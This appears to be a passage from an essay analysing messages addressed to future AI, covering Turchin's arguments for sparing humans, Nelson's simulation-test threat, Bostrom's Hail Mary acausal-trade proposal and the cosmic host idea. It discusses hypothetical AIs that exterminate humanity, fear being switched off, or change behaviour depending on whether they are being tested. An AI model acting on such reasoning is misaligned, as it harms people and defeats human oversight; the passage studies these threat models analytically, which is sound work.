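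A sender who doesn't know how the reader works has to put values in the message's content, where any reader that decodes it can find them, because the sender can't rely on hidden patterns to convey kindness. Hidden patterns are a bigger concern for AI developers, who often train one model on the output of a closely related one. If an AI wrote part of the message, its quirks might pass to related models that trained on it.

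### A reader that already wants to help

If a mind's builders gave it the goal of doing what humans want but couldn't specify what that was, it could use a message as evidence of our values. Bostrom's preferred goal for a superintelligence, coherent extrapolated volition, is of this kind. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A mind with that goal would have strong reason to study our diaries and court records, and its main problem would be inferring our values from them correctly.

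In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) asks any AI that believes it shares human values but still wants to exterminate us to consider that there may be a sign error somewhere in its computation. This is good advice for an AI that wants to get human values right, but it would give a paperclip maximiser no reason to act differently.

Alexander thinks it is circular to hope that an AI will adopt his values after learning to simulate him, because an AI that consulted simulated humans about their values would already need some of the values he most wants it to have, such as respect for what other people think. A message that explains human values can't make its reader respect them. An AI built by aliens to serve them would presumably treat our message as information about a foreign species.

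### Turchin's message to any future AI

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, tries to persuade an AI that has goals of its own and no interest in ours. He mainly addresses what he calls a Young AI, which has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. Around 40 arguments aim to show that, whatever it wants, it will get more of it by keeping humans alive. They fall into five groups:

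- *Advice.* An AI that cooperates with people and lets them switch it off is more likely to achieve its goals.
- *Doubts about reality.* The AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats humans.
- *Philosophical landmines.* These are problems that might paralyse an AI that ignored the earlier advice.
- *A universal deal.* Minds that can't communicate, including aliens and later AIs, would all do better if each preserved its creators.
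- *Usefulness.* Living humans are worth more to the AI than the atoms in their bodies.

Turchin calculates that human atoms would be worth less than one part in 100 billion to the AI. This is plausible, since human bodies make up only about a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But to spare humans, the AI would also have to keep the planet habitable and accept the risk that they might try to switch it off, so their atoms are a small part of what it would give up.

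The simulation argument develops a proposal that Rolf Nelson made in 2007. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would ask it to simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead, and to switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could not then tell whether it was in one of these simulations.

The strength of this argument depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is being tested, *c* the share of its resources that sparing humans would cost in the real world, and *r* the value of passing the test compared with having the whole real world. Sparing humans is the better choice if:

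*p × r > (1 − p) × c*

Turchin suggests that one millionth of an AI's resources would be enough for humanity. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is in a test, giving up those resources makes sense only if passing is worth at least a thousandth as much to it as the real world. An AI that valued simulated paperclips might accept this. One that valued only real paperclips would gain nothing by passing, so it would keep the resources unless it were certain it was in a test, in which case it would have no reason to prefer either choice.

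The AI might also imagine a simulator that rewards it for killing humans. Turchin replies that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI can later reverse a decision to spare humans but can't undo killing them. This is a good reason to wait if waiting is safe, but an AI that feared being switched off might not think it was.

When Turchin (2017) posted an earlier version of *Message to Any Future AI*, a commenter objected that he would obviously argue against exterminating humanity whether or not it was in an AI's interest, so his arguments were weak evidence. The objection is right about the plea as testimony, because if humans would send the same message either way, the AI can't learn from it whether exterminating them is in its interest. A driller has the same difficulty with a message on a marker that nothing valuable is buried below.

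Turchin answered that a reader should examine an argument before discounting it, and that an offer is different from a plea. If he promises ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to think he will deliver them. The commenter replied that Turchin might be lying about the deal. Turchin's better point is that a promise such as Nelson's gives the AI a fact about the world that it couldn't have worked out by thinking, though the AI would still have to believe that humans could someday keep the promise. A general argument, by contrast, runs into Alexander's problem, because an AI clever enough to check it could probably have thought of it. Chakrabarti concedes this in the letter, telling the AI that it probably knows the arguments and can refute them.

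Turchin also worried that existing books about AI could read like instructions for taking over the world. The experiment by Tice's team supports this worry, because the model made bad choices less often when most discussion of AI was missing from its training data. His message may therefore be more likely to work as training data than as an argument, but it would be one document among billions. If it is meant as training data, the landmines and the threat of simulated punishment look like a mistake, because they portray humans and AIs as enemies.

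### The Hail Mary proposal

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers what programmers could do if they can't specify human values in time. They could instead give their AI the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe. Some of those might have values close to ours, or at least respect the species that build AIs.

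In one version, the AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences would build. But it would have to guess what they built, and its copies might be poor, because a crude physical measure of similarity would rate a large person as closer to a cylinder of the same size than to a small person. In another version, the AI would work out what the aliens would tell it to do if it could ask them, without receiving any message from them. The programmers would still have to define a superintelligent agent well enough for the AI to recognise one in its model of the world.

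Bostrom's new version uses acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. The programmers would give their AI the goal of having every distant superintelligence make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. A cookie takes almost no resources to make, but the AI can't make one in another superintelligence's part of the universe. It would therefore be willing to give the distant superintelligences some influence over what it does here in exchange for cookies there.

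In simplified form, the AI would try to maximise:

*U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)*

*U₁* is the AI's main goal, *U₂* is the fraction of independent alien AIs that make a cookie, and *γ* is the weight on cookies. Suppose the programmers fail and *U₁* ends up being the number of paperclips, which is proportional to the number of galaxies the AI controls. Suppose also that it controls 100 billion galaxies and *γ* is 0.1. Persuading 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies would raise *U* by 0.1 per cent, so the AI would give up to 100 million galaxies for it. Bostrom's figure of a billion doesn't follow from his formula.

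He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of this gain, that only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. With the corrected figure, humans would get 100 galaxies instead of his thousand. The proposal is attractive because either number would be plenty to satisfy many human wants, so a small amount of goodwill would be enough.

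The cookie poses much the same problem as a one-way message. Aliens have to work out which file our AI will reward without being told. The file should be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation like ours, so that our AI doesn't reward minds that can't reciprocate. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could try an enormous number of files, so it would only have to narrow down the possibilities.

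Bostrom regards the proposal as second-best, for use if nobody can program something like coherent extrapolated volition. It also can't help a sender whose reader is an AI that somebody else built, because its programmers have to give it the desire for cookies. And if no other superintelligences exist, or none cares about humans, the AI gains nothing by being kind to us.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might have reason to respect distant minds even if nobody programs it to. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate on the largest scale, which could be advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If these beings agree on norms for how others should behave, he argues, we and our AIs may have moral and practical reasons to follow those norms.

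The idea assumes that the host's members exist, reason in a way we would recognise, coordinate with one another, and care about what happens far beyond their own territory. It also assumes that their preferences give us a reason to comply and that our AI can discover them. The speed of light makes coordination difficult, and some advanced civilisations might prefer to hide or have no interest in anyone else. If a single power simply enforced its wishes, an AI would have a practical reason to obey but not obviously a moral one.

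Discussion in 2026 has turned to whether current language models would accept such norms. In early tests, models received written constitutions with instructions to give weight to the cosmic host. Results varied between model families, but a tendency to put humans first was hard to change. This is mildly reassuring about models trained on human writing, though it can't show what a superintelligence would conclude.

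If the host had a norm against destroying one's creators, an AI might spare humans without sharing any of our other values. But nobody knows the host's norms, and they might not favour us. Bostrom thinks the host might want humans to build superintelligence, and it could want that without caring whether the builders survived.
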